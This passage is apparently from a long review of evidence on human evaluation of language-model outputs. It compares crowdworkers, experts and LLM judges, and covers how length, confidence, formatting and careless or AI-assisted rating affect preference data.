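GPT-2's stories often drifted from the prompt. The teachers easily spotted this, but workers who saw one story at a time hardly marked GPT-2 down for it. The ranges in the first row come from repeating that task with new workers on three days. On one of those days, human and GPT-2 stories scored almost the same for relevance. Workers who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together did notice the difference.

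The design favoured the teachers. The same three rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they already had a standard in mind when they read GPT-2's. Each group of workers in the one-at-a-time task saw only one kind of story. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most workers rated only one or two. Part of the gap therefore came from practice rather than expertise. Haste also contributed, because about 42% of the ratings of human stories came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on each one.

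The teachers didn't agree well with each other either, except on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54. On likability it was slightly below zero. Two of them met to discuss 60 stories on which their scores were far apart. In about 20% of cases, one teacher disagreed with their own earlier score. After discussion, the two agreed on 80% of the stories.

Later work suggests that familiarity with machine writing matters more than general skill with language. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to identify machine-written articles. Four of them rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing. They flagged about 57% of the machine-written articles but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, though their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The other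 five often used language models to write or edit, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

Nine people is a small sample, and the researchers recruited four of the five because they resembled an early top performer. But as a group, the five stayed accurate on 240 new articles, including some the researchers had tried to make harder to detect. The researchers gave them no special training. A study that recruits "experts" by degree or job title may miss the experience the task needs.

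### Close to ChatGPT in style, far behind in knowledge

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitation models to check this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained existing models, the largest being Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

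About 70 Mechanical Turk workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They could choose either answer or call them equal. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure counts every tie in full, so it isn't a win rate. If ties count as half a win, the win rate could be from 35% to 70%, depending on how many of those answers were ties.

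Tests with known answers gave a very different picture. One was Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions such as who sang a particular song:

| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B before imitation training | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B after imitation training | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

The training made the model slightly worse at recalling facts and did not improve its results on a broad test of school and professional subjects or on a programming test. General conversations mostly taught it to write like ChatGPT. The models could learn facts when the training targeted them. LLaMA 13B scored 27 on the fact-recall test after training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions.

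Workers could see that change in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT on a second try 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Workers could also see whether an answer stuck to the request. The imitation models did this far better than the models they started from, which is a real improvement that a rater would be right to reward.

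Crowdworkers couldn't easily see whether the content was true. Gudibande and colleagues show two answers to a question about how the machine-learning method actor-critic improves on another method, REINFORCE. Both answers open with an overview, list about four differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitation model's is entirely wrong and, among other errors, describes a part that REINFORCE doesn't have. Workers who had never studied the subject would have had to look it up, and they had little reason to when they were paid about $15 an hour for a batch of short tasks.

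The researchers had also removed all programming prompts because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably. This was sensible, but it probably helped the imitation models in the comparison, since programming was one of their weakest areas.

The study doesn't show how many errors the workers missed, because the researchers tested the models' knowledge with separate questions and didn't fact-check the answers to the 255 prompts. Some of those prompts may have been easy enough for a small model to handle well. Measuring missed errors requires checking the same answers that the workers rated, as Hosking and colleagues did in a later experiment. The workers' ratings did reflect ability to some extent, since they rose with the size of the underlying model, as did the test scores. GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, followed the same trends as the workers, so style can skew a model's ratings too.

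### Pairs with an objectively better answer

A cleaner test would use pairs in which one answer is plainly right and the other is better written. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. The 100 pairs adapted from existing datasets differ in ordinary ways, while the other 319 are designed to mislead raters. To make many of these, the researchers had a weaker model answer the instruction and a stronger model answer a similar but different one. A rater who judges by polish will choose the stronger model's answer, even though it responds to the wrong instruction.

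Two of the researchers independently judged a sample of 80 LLMBar pairs and agreed on 94% of them, with 90% agreement on the ordinary pairs and 95% on the traps. Zeng and colleagues contrast this level of agreement with the 66% in *AlpacaFarm* and 63% in MT-Bench, although the MT-Bench figure counts ties, which LLMBar doesn't allow.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of pairs. The researchers discarded or rewrote any pair in which neither answer was objectively better, and the people who agreed 94% of the time had built the test themselves. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about experts in general, but it does show that raters can agree almost every time when the question has an answer and they know what to look for.

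Zeng and colleagues designed LLMBar to test LLM judges and didn't try it on crowdworkers. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the pairs designed to make the worse answer look better. The same comparison with crowdworkers would measure how much polish misleads them, and researchers wouldn't have to decide whose preferences should count.

### When experts and ordinary readers want different things

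On some tasks, the crowd can disagree with experts without being wrong. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages that AI models and trained writers wrote in imitation of well-known authors. The judges were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific.

When the models worked from a prompt alone, the two groups disagreed about which writing was better. The AI's win rate was roughly 27% among the trained writers (odds ratio 0.13) and roughly 57% among the general readers (odds ratio 1.82). After ChatGPT was trained on each author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages, with win rates of 58% among the writers and 70% among the general readers.

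The trained writers agreed with each other more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 on the quality of the prompted passages, compared with 0.08. One general reader's choice was almost useless for predicting another's, but there were enough choices for the average to show a clear preference. The writers' higher agreement may partly reflect a shared education. They had also written the human passages, so although nobody judged their own work, they were judging the work of people with similar training.

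Whether 27% or 57% is the better figure depends on who the writing is for. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) recruited 131 lay judges alongside its expert writers because experts don't always represent the people who buy books. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies that split the same way. In some, average readers rated AI writing above human writing, and in one, literary experts preferred the professional writers.

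*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) draws on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers rated the responses on 21 components, such as validating the person's feelings or giving practical advice.

Weighted kappa between the crowd and the experts ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives the median as 0.20, but its component-by-component figures support 0.33.) The median between experts was 0.58. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 components.

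One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts saw this as dismissing the other person's feelings, because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but three others saw it as validating the feelings, showing understanding or encouraging the person to say more. Workers on one of the four sets of conversations had an hour of training but still fell short of the experts.

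Some of this disagreement matters less for win rates than for scores. If workers are equally generous to both chatbots, their generosity cancels out when they choose between them. Weighted kappa still counts it as disagreement with experts, so 0.33 probably understates how often crowdworkers and experts would prefer the same reply.

Kumar and colleagues also had ratings for one set of conversations from the people who had described their problems. The crowd agreed with these people better than the experts did on six of nine components, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The researchers caution that the crowd and these people may both have rated generously out of politeness. But if a reply is meant to make someone feel understood, that person's own rating is the nearest thing to a verified answer.

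### Two checks of Arena's votes

Two groups have rechecked votes from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Chiang and colleagues, who ran the site, concluded that their results confirmed the "decent quality" of its votes. Surge AI disagreed with most of the votes it examined and called the site's ranking broken. Surge AI sells expert ratings to AI developers, so it benefits if developers stop trusting free votes, while Chiang and colleagues benefit if developers keep trusting them.

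| | Chiang and colleagues | Surge AI |
|---|---|---|
| Votes checked | 160, chosen at random | 500, method of choice not given |
| Models | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo | Not given |
| Judges | Graduate students at Berkeley | Not given |
| Procedure | Models' names hidden, facts checked online, 3 to 5 minutes per pair | Not given |
| Treatment of ties | Not given | Not given |
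| Disagreement with the votes | 17% to 27% | 52% |

Chiang and colleagues found that voters agreed with an expert in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of cases for the pair that included Llama-2-13B and 79.4% for the pair that included GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers attributed most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

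These percentages look good partly because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than both opponents. Voters preferred it to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and one expert preferred it 89.4% of the time. If there were no ties, two people choosing independently at those rates would agree on about 75% of pairs by chance (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), slightly more than the 72.8% on which the voters and the expert actually agreed. The table below applies the same calculation to the other comparisons.

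| Comparison | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1, Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 75% | −0.07 |
| Voters and expert 2, Llama-2-13B | 77.8% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Experts 1 and 2, Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 79% | 0.51 |
| Voters and expert 1, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 67% | 0.20 |
| Voters and expert 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.1% | 71% | 0.42 |
| Experts 1 and 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 76% | 0.16 |

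If raters did call ties, chance agreement would be lower and the kappas higher. Still, the check supports a narrower conclusion than the one Chiang and colleagues drew. Voters and experts agreed on which model was better, but they often disagreed about when the weaker model had won. Voters also made the contest look closer than it was, with win rates for GPT-4-Turbo 6 to 13 percentage points below the experts', as we would expect if some votes were close to random.

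Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it handled ties. If each vote had only two possible outcomes, random votes would disagree with Surge AI's judges half the time, so 52% would mean that the votes carried no information. The votes Chiang and colleagues checked did carry information, since they favored the stronger model about four times out of five. If ties counted as a separate verdict, 52% is about the rate at which MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other, so Surge AI might have disagreed with nearly as many of another expert's ratings.

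Which votes are checked matters just as much. Disagreement would be far more common on votes between two leading models than on votes between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and more common still on votes that already looked suspicious. With 500 votes, the margin of sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but only if the sample is random.

Surge AI gives two convincing examples. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). In the other, the winning answer misplaced a line of Dorothy's in *The Wizard of Oz*. Voters do sometimes reward false answers, including ones they could have checked with a calculator, but two chosen examples can't show how often.

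Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had 32 crowdworkers from Surge AI, picked for their good records, judge conversations with four chatbots. Three chatbot developers and two groups of students judged conversations from the same collection. When choosing the better of two conversations overall, agreement between the crowdworkers and the developers had an alpha of only 0.22. The developers also saw much bigger differences between the chatbots than the crowdworkers did. Three developers are too few to support firm conclusions, but Arena's votes show the same pattern, with the crowd's verdicts closer to 50%.

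### Where crowds match experts

Crowdworkers agree most with experts when ranking models that differ clearly in quality. In MultiPref, Jha found that the two groups ranked six models in the same order. Switching from one group to the other moved a model's win rate by at most 2.8 points. Shifts of this size can still reorder models that are nearly level, and Jha calculates that they would change at least one position in a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

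Verdicts on individual pairs are less certain. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Random error alone could produce this rate, although Jha takes it as evidence that the choice of raters matters. If all four raters chose the better answer 80% of the time and never called a tie, two raters would agree on the better answer with probability 0.64 and on the worse one with probability 0.04. When both groups were unanimous, they would choose opposite winners in 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 ÷ 0.68², or about 11%, of cases.

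Crowds can also judge qualities that are visible in the text, as long as they see the answers side by side. Once Mechanical Turk workers saw GPT-2's stories next to human ones, they noticed that GPT-2's did not stick to the prompt. Neither the workers nor the teachers saw much difference in grammar between GPT-2's stories and the human ones.

The evidence is much weaker for answers whose quality depends on facts the rater doesn't know. Gudibande and colleagues' workers gave a model ratings close to ChatGPT's, though it scored half as well on factual questions, and Arena's voters missed errors that graduate students found with a few minutes of searching. A developer who wants to know whether medical or legal answers are correct needs people who can check them. For answers that offer fiction or comfort, experts and ordinary users may both judge well by different standards, and the developer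 has to decide whose standard the product should meet.

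## Experiments that change one feature of an answer

Comparing crowdworkers with experts shows how often they choose different answers, but seldom why. The winning answer is often longer, tidier and more confident than the losing one, and it may also be more useful, so any of these differences could explain the choice. Agreement statistics can't identify which one did, because raters who are all misled by a confident tone will agree with each other.

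Experiments can separate these causes. Researchers write two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as how confident it sounds, and ask people to judge them. If both versions state the same facts and people rate the confident one as more accurate, the tone misled them. It is hard to change one feature without changing others, so several of the results below are weaker than they look.

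### Which errors lower a score

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two studies with workers from Prolific. The first used 900 texts written by four language models and by people. The tasks were to summarise a news article, describe a product or answer a how-to question. One group of workers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

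The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest.

The low weight on factual errors may mean that the workers who gave scores didn't care much about facts, or that they didn't notice the mistakes. The regression doesn't show which. It also relied on the first group's marks instead of verified errors. If those marks were often wrong, as the second study suggests, the regression would underestimate how much a real error lowers a score.

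### Attentive raters who misjudge facts

Some pairs in the first study included a text that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated these mismatched texts below the other text in the pair over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the texts.

Workers also rated the mismatched texts as less factual and more self-contradictory. This was a mistake, because the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request, and true instructions for mending a bicycle are still true when they appear under a question about gin. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences their answers to the narrower questions.

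A worker can pass every attention check and still be a poor judge of whether an answer is true. Workers also don't always pay attention. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which used longer texts, only 24% of workers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants and offered a bonus for passing.

### Missed errors in confident answers

For the second study, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new answers with five models. They added a hidden instruction to most of the prompts, telling the model to sound either cautious or authoritative, or to use either simple or complex language. Workers saw only the answers. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error, or about 60 in each style. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error according to each group, leaving out refusals:

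| Hidden instruction | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers reported fewer errors than the researchers did in every style. Their rate was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers, but less than a quarter for every other style. Workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many errors there as in the cautious ones.

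With only about 60 checked answers per style, some of these differences could be due to chance. Workers reported an error rate 22 percentage points lower than the researchers' for assertive answers and 5 points lower for cautious ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two gaps is roughly 2 to 32 points, so workers probably miss more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but how many more is very uncertain. The gap for answers with no added instruction was 16 points, which is too close to 22 to establish that workers miss more errors in assertive answers than in a model's ordinary ones.

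Individual workers probably noticed more errors than the table shows. In the first study, about four workers checked each answer and the majority decided. If the second study used the same rule, an error that only one worker spotted would not have been counted. Assuming that workers made independent judgments and raised no false alarms, the table's figures would be consistent with each worker spotting about 30% of the errors in ordinary answers and 18% of those in assertive ones, which are still low rates.

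The pay helps to explain these results. Workers received 60p for checking a pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a worker had to read the prompt and both answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, as the instructions asked.

Complexity had less effect. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers with complex language than in those with simple language, but the difference was only about four answers out of 60, and the workers' rates hardly changed.

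*When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026) found a similar effect from a label. Participants read a chatbot's answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics, some labelled as high confidence and some as low. They rated the accuracy of the high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and the low-confidence ones at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the label changed perceived accuracy as much as actual correctness did. Both gaps are small, about a sixth of the usual spread of ratings.

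### Why the correlations don't show cause

Across all the answers in the second study, overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations alone don't show that a confident tone raises scores, since better answers may sound more assertive because they contain more definite information.

The wording of the question may also have raised the first correlation. Workers rated assertiveness under the heading "Persuasiveness" by judging how assertive and persuasive the answer was, and few people would call a bad answer persuasive.

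The hidden instructions give better evidence of cause because the researchers assigned them without regard to how good the answer would be. Assertive and complex answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. In response to a question about how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and then described ordinary gin. The assertive instruction produced a recipe for sloe gin, which raters had good reason to prefer regardless of tone. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

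*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) started with one neutral answer and had a model add phrases such as "Undoubtedly" or "I'm not sure", while keeping the content and level of detail the same. If Hosking and colleagues had used this cleaner method, a higher score for the confident version could only have come from its wording.

### Wrong answers against short ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested several features at once. They chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each one in 12 ways. Some versions were correct and others had false claims, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The researchers read all the answers and edited those that didn't have the intended features.

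They then paired every version with every other, in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. The raters were 377 Mechanical Turk workers, who had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. Twenty experts judged 200 of the comparisons, taking about two minutes each. They were experts only in the sense of holding at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The table gives Elo scores for seven of the 12 versions:

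| Version of the answer | Workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| About three major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes, long | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |

The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. In the workers' ratings, correct answers scored 66 points higher than answers of the same length with major errors, which gives the correct answer an expected win rate of 59%. In the experts' ratings, the gap was 270 points, for an expected win rate of 83%.

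Workers preferred a long answer with major errors to a correct answer half as long. The long answer had an expected win rate of 58% among workers, but only 31% among experts.

Careless clicking could explain part of the workers' results, because random votes push all the scores closer together. But random votes shrink every gap by roughly the same proportion, so they can't explain why workers penalized shorter answers more than major errors. Among workers, halving an answer's length lowered its score by 93 points on average, while adding major errors lowered it by 50. Among experts, the drops were 154 and 234 points.

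The experts' scores are imprecise because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Chance could explain many of the smaller differences in their column, but not the 270-point gap. Kappa between workers and experts was 0.08, so the two groups agreed on individual pairs barely more often than they would have by chance.

Wu and Aji also tested fluency, and conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers with grammatical mistakes. The workers' scores support this only weakly, since the long versions scored nearly the same, at 1025 and 1015. A fairer reading is that a few grammatical mistakes lower the workers' score for an answer about as much as three major false claims. Experts preferred the answers with grammatical mistakes, by 1108 to 892. Only GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, clearly preferred major factual errors to bad grammar, by 861 to 771.

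### Longer answers and padded answers

A 50-word answer usually has fewer useful suggestions than a 100-word one, so raters may have good reason to prefer the longer answer. To find out whether length itself influences raters, researchers have to make the worse answer the longer one, or add words without adding content.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the first of these with practising lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal documents at three levels of quality by varying how much analysis, precision and other qualities they asked for. In 99.3% of pairs, the better document was also longer. The researchers then replaced the weaker document in 300 of the pairs with one made to the same standard but longer than the better document, and twelve lawyers judged those pairs again. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the replacement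 had about 1,300.

The win rate of the excellent documents fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changed. The two win rates can then be split into an effect of length, L, and an effect of everything else, Q:

- Before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- After: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original lead.

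Yang and colleagues warn that this doesn't measure length bias alone, because the longer replacements may have contained more useful analysis. The warning is fair, but another of their results suggests that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. In the original comparisons, they preferred the better document 64% of the time when the difference was at most 337 words and 66% when it was more than about 960. If they had valued the extra analysis, a much longer document should have had a bigger advantage. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience, but they also judged quickly, typically taking just under two minutes per comparison.

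Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried the second approach, adding words without useful content. They had a model rewrite answers to ordinary questions with more of one feature: padding, lists, jargon, vagueness or, in a separate set of questions, agreement with the user. Both answers in a pair were rewrites, so that the rewriting wouldn't favour either. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgment was used.

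People were less easily fooled than the earlier results would suggest. On average, having more of a feature had a slight negative correlation with winning the human vote (−0.12), compared with +0.36 for a reward model. The raters may have been unusually careful, since most had passed a Prolific test for AI tasks and had to justify each choice in writing. Padding may also be easier to spot next to a shorter answer with the same content.

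The studies are consistent if people dislike padding they notice but take length as a sign of substance when they can't easily check it. Two other findings support this. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident that a model's answer was correct, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate.

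The strength of raters' preference for longer answers may also depend on the language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, the preference was strongest in Hindi, where human raters chose the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time. The test did not deliberately vary length, so the longer Hindi answers may have been better.

### Formatting and answer order

Lists were the main exception in Bharadwaj and colleagues' results. Workers chose the version with a list about as often as the reward models did, and models in the study chose lists 89.5% of the time. In a sample of existing preference data, when only one answer had a list, people picked that answer 65.5% of the time, though the answers also differed in content.

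*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a much weaker preference. It compared answers in plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple format for headings, bold text and lists. Two people each judged 30 pairs and preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of five LLM judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 60 human judgments, the 57% is compatible with either no preference or a fairly strong one, so the study shows little about people in general.

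Answer order seems to matter less. Wu and Aji describe their workers as almost unbiased in their introduction, but report a notable preference for the first answer in their analysis. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time, so order could have decided no more than about one in ten.

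*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that raters favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which analysed pairs in random order, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. The even split among people could still include some raters who favour the first answer and others who favour the second.

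### When a preference for style is a bias

People may want the kind of answer they choose. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. The same is true of lists and plain statements. Numbered steps serve someone cooking from a recipe better than a paragraph containing the same words, and needless hedges make a correct answer tiresome to read.

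A preference for a style is a bias when it leads raters to misjudge what the rating is supposed to measure, so the same preference can be a bias in one study and not in another. In the studies by Hosking and colleagues, the workers who gave overall scores could use any criteria they liked, so a worker who scored an answer higher for its confident tone was following the instructions. The workers who marked errors had a narrower task with a right answer, so they were making a mistake when they missed more false statements in assertive answers.

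Soumik uses a different standard for LLM judges and calls a preference a bias if human readers don't share it. This standard makes sense for a machine meant to stand in for people, but it can't reveal people's own biases.

Votes won by good formatting should count when a developer uses a win rate to show that people like its chatbot's answers more, but they inflate the result when the developer claims that the chatbot knows more. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models learned ChatGPT's style but few of its facts, so a win rate for them could have supported the first claim but not the second.

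Some of Wu and Aji's workers might have noticed the false claims and preferred the longer answers anyway, perhaps because the rest of the advice was useful. The researchers also asked workers to judge accuracy alone, which rules out that explanation. Short correct answers scored 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors scored 955, giving the correct answers an expected win rate of 51%. Most of these workers therefore either hadn't noticed the errors or weren't trying to find them.

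Confidence can be a useful clue to whether an answer is right, so trusting a confident answer isn't always a mistake. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with 210 people, who read a model's messages about where it had placed puzzle pieces and judged whether it was right. Hedged messages made people less likely to think the model was correct. When the researchers added hedges to the messages about wrong moves, people also became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. They didn't improve in the same way when the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors.

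A rater who relies on tone will judge accuracy well only if the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. In the answers that Hosking and colleagues checked, a hidden instruction set the tone, so the tone did not indicate whether the model knew the subject.

Length is harder to classify because longer answers often contain more useful detail. Some leaderboards try to remove the whole effect of length with a statistical adjustment, but doing so also removes credit for that detail. Researchers could separate the effects of length and useful detail by marking the false and repetitive sentences and asking raters to choose again.

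## Evidence on careless, automated and AI-assisted rating

Some raters click without reading, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, raters have also been able to ask a chatbot which answer to pick. The experiments on style rested on the assumption that a person had read both answers and made the choice. Researchers have mostly looked for careless and chatbot-assisted answering in opinion surveys and writing tasks rather than in comparisons of chatbot answers, so their figures are better evidence about online workers in general than about any particular set of preference data.

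### Platforms and filters

In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same eight-minute survey to about 500 Americans on each of several platforms, none of which funded the study. A respondent counted as high-quality only if they passed at least four of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, shared no internet address or location with another respondent, wrote no nonsense in the comment box and didn't tick a box saying their own data was poor. On Prolific, 68% of respondents met this standard, compared with 26% on Mechanical Turk.

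When told to select "strongly agree", 94% of Mechanical Turk workers did so, and 98% could multiply three by four, so the 26% doesn't mean that three-quarters of them ignored the questions. The criteria that excluded the most workers were sharing a location with another respondent (47%) and admitting that their own data was poor (46%). Two accounts that share a location may belong to one person, but they may also belong to neighbours.

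A memory test in the same survey is easier to interpret. Respondents watched one of three short videos and later picked its description from a list of three. On Prolific 83% chose correctly, and on Mechanical Turk 52%. A third of guesses would be right, so about 75% of the Prolific workers and 28% of the Mechanical Turk workers probably knew the answer. Respondents also answered one question about green energy twice, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.87 on Prolific and 0.54 on Mechanical Turk.

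Filters made almost as much difference as the choice of platform. CloudResearch, another company in the comparison, recruited from Mechanical Turk's workforce but admitted only workers on its approved list and blocked duplicate addresses and suspicious locations. Of its respondents, 62% were high-quality. Filtering also lowered the cost of each high-quality respondent, from $4.36 through Mechanical Turk directly to $2.00 through CloudResearch.

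An earlier dispute was about the same point. Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, first compared platforms without filters and found that only Prolific provided high-quality data on every measure. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) pointed out that most of the team worked for Prolific. According to Douglas and colleagues, CloudResearch's staff had discovered that the Prolific team had switched off many of CloudResearch's filters. Peer and colleagues then ran a second study with filters on, in which CloudResearch also did well but Mechanical Turk still did badly. *Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels* (2022) corrected an error in the results on dishonesty and reported that the conclusions stayed the same.

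*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) offers the closest of these comparisons to chatbot rating. Workers compared the picture quality of video clips, and the researchers repeated the test five times with new groups on each platform, using only Mechanical Turk workers they had already vetted. Average ratings from the two platforms had a correlation of 0.94. A well-chosen crowd can therefore produce repeatable averages, at least for flaws that anyone can see, such as a frozen picture. A false statement about interest rates in a chatbot's answer is much harder to spot.

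### Checks that careless workers pass

Researchers often admit only workers with an approval rating, the share of their past work that clients accepted, of at least 95%. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) found that this filter no longer worked. The study tested ordinary workers, workers with a 95% rating, and "Masters", a small group Amazon had picked for consistently good work. Everyone answered a questionnaire about mobile phones in which each item appeared twice in different words, so an attentive person's answers should match.

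Among workers recruited without any filter, the average correlation between the two versions was only 0.11. It was above 0.7 among the Masters, but requiring a 95% approval rating made no significant difference. This is probably because, as *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* notes, academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, however poor the answers, so careless workers rarely get the rejections that would lower their rating.

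Easy attention checks didn't help either. Nearly all the ordinary workers could calculate 17 − 12, and excluding the few who couldn't left the correlation almost unchanged. But fewer than 20% of the ordinary workers also gave correct answers to three common-sense items, such as whether a person with a cancer diagnosis is likely to feel glad. Shimoni and Axelrod were strict in accepting only the strongest possible disagreement with that item, but at least 90% of Masters passed all five checks. The arithmetic questions probably failed as a test because they stood out from the rest of the questionnaire, so even workers who were skimming would notice them.

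Some workers also pass checks by luck. *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?* describes Mechanical Turk workers who gave sensible answers to some questions and absurd answers to others. This pattern makes sense if many of them clicked at random but favoured the right-hand end of the scale, because they would then pass every check whose correct answer was on the right. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Mechanical Turk workers did reasonably well on common attention checks, but most failed a less familiar test.

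Randomising the order of the answers stops a rater who always picks the right-hand one from favouring either model. But if all raters see a pair in the same order, those who always pick the right-hand answer will always agree with each other, and their agreement will look like reliability.

### How often workers use AI to write

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate of AI use by crowdworkers. In June 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They trained a small language model to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. The human examples came from a study published before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers produced the ChatGPT examples by giving it the workers' instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of the examples it hadn't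 seen.

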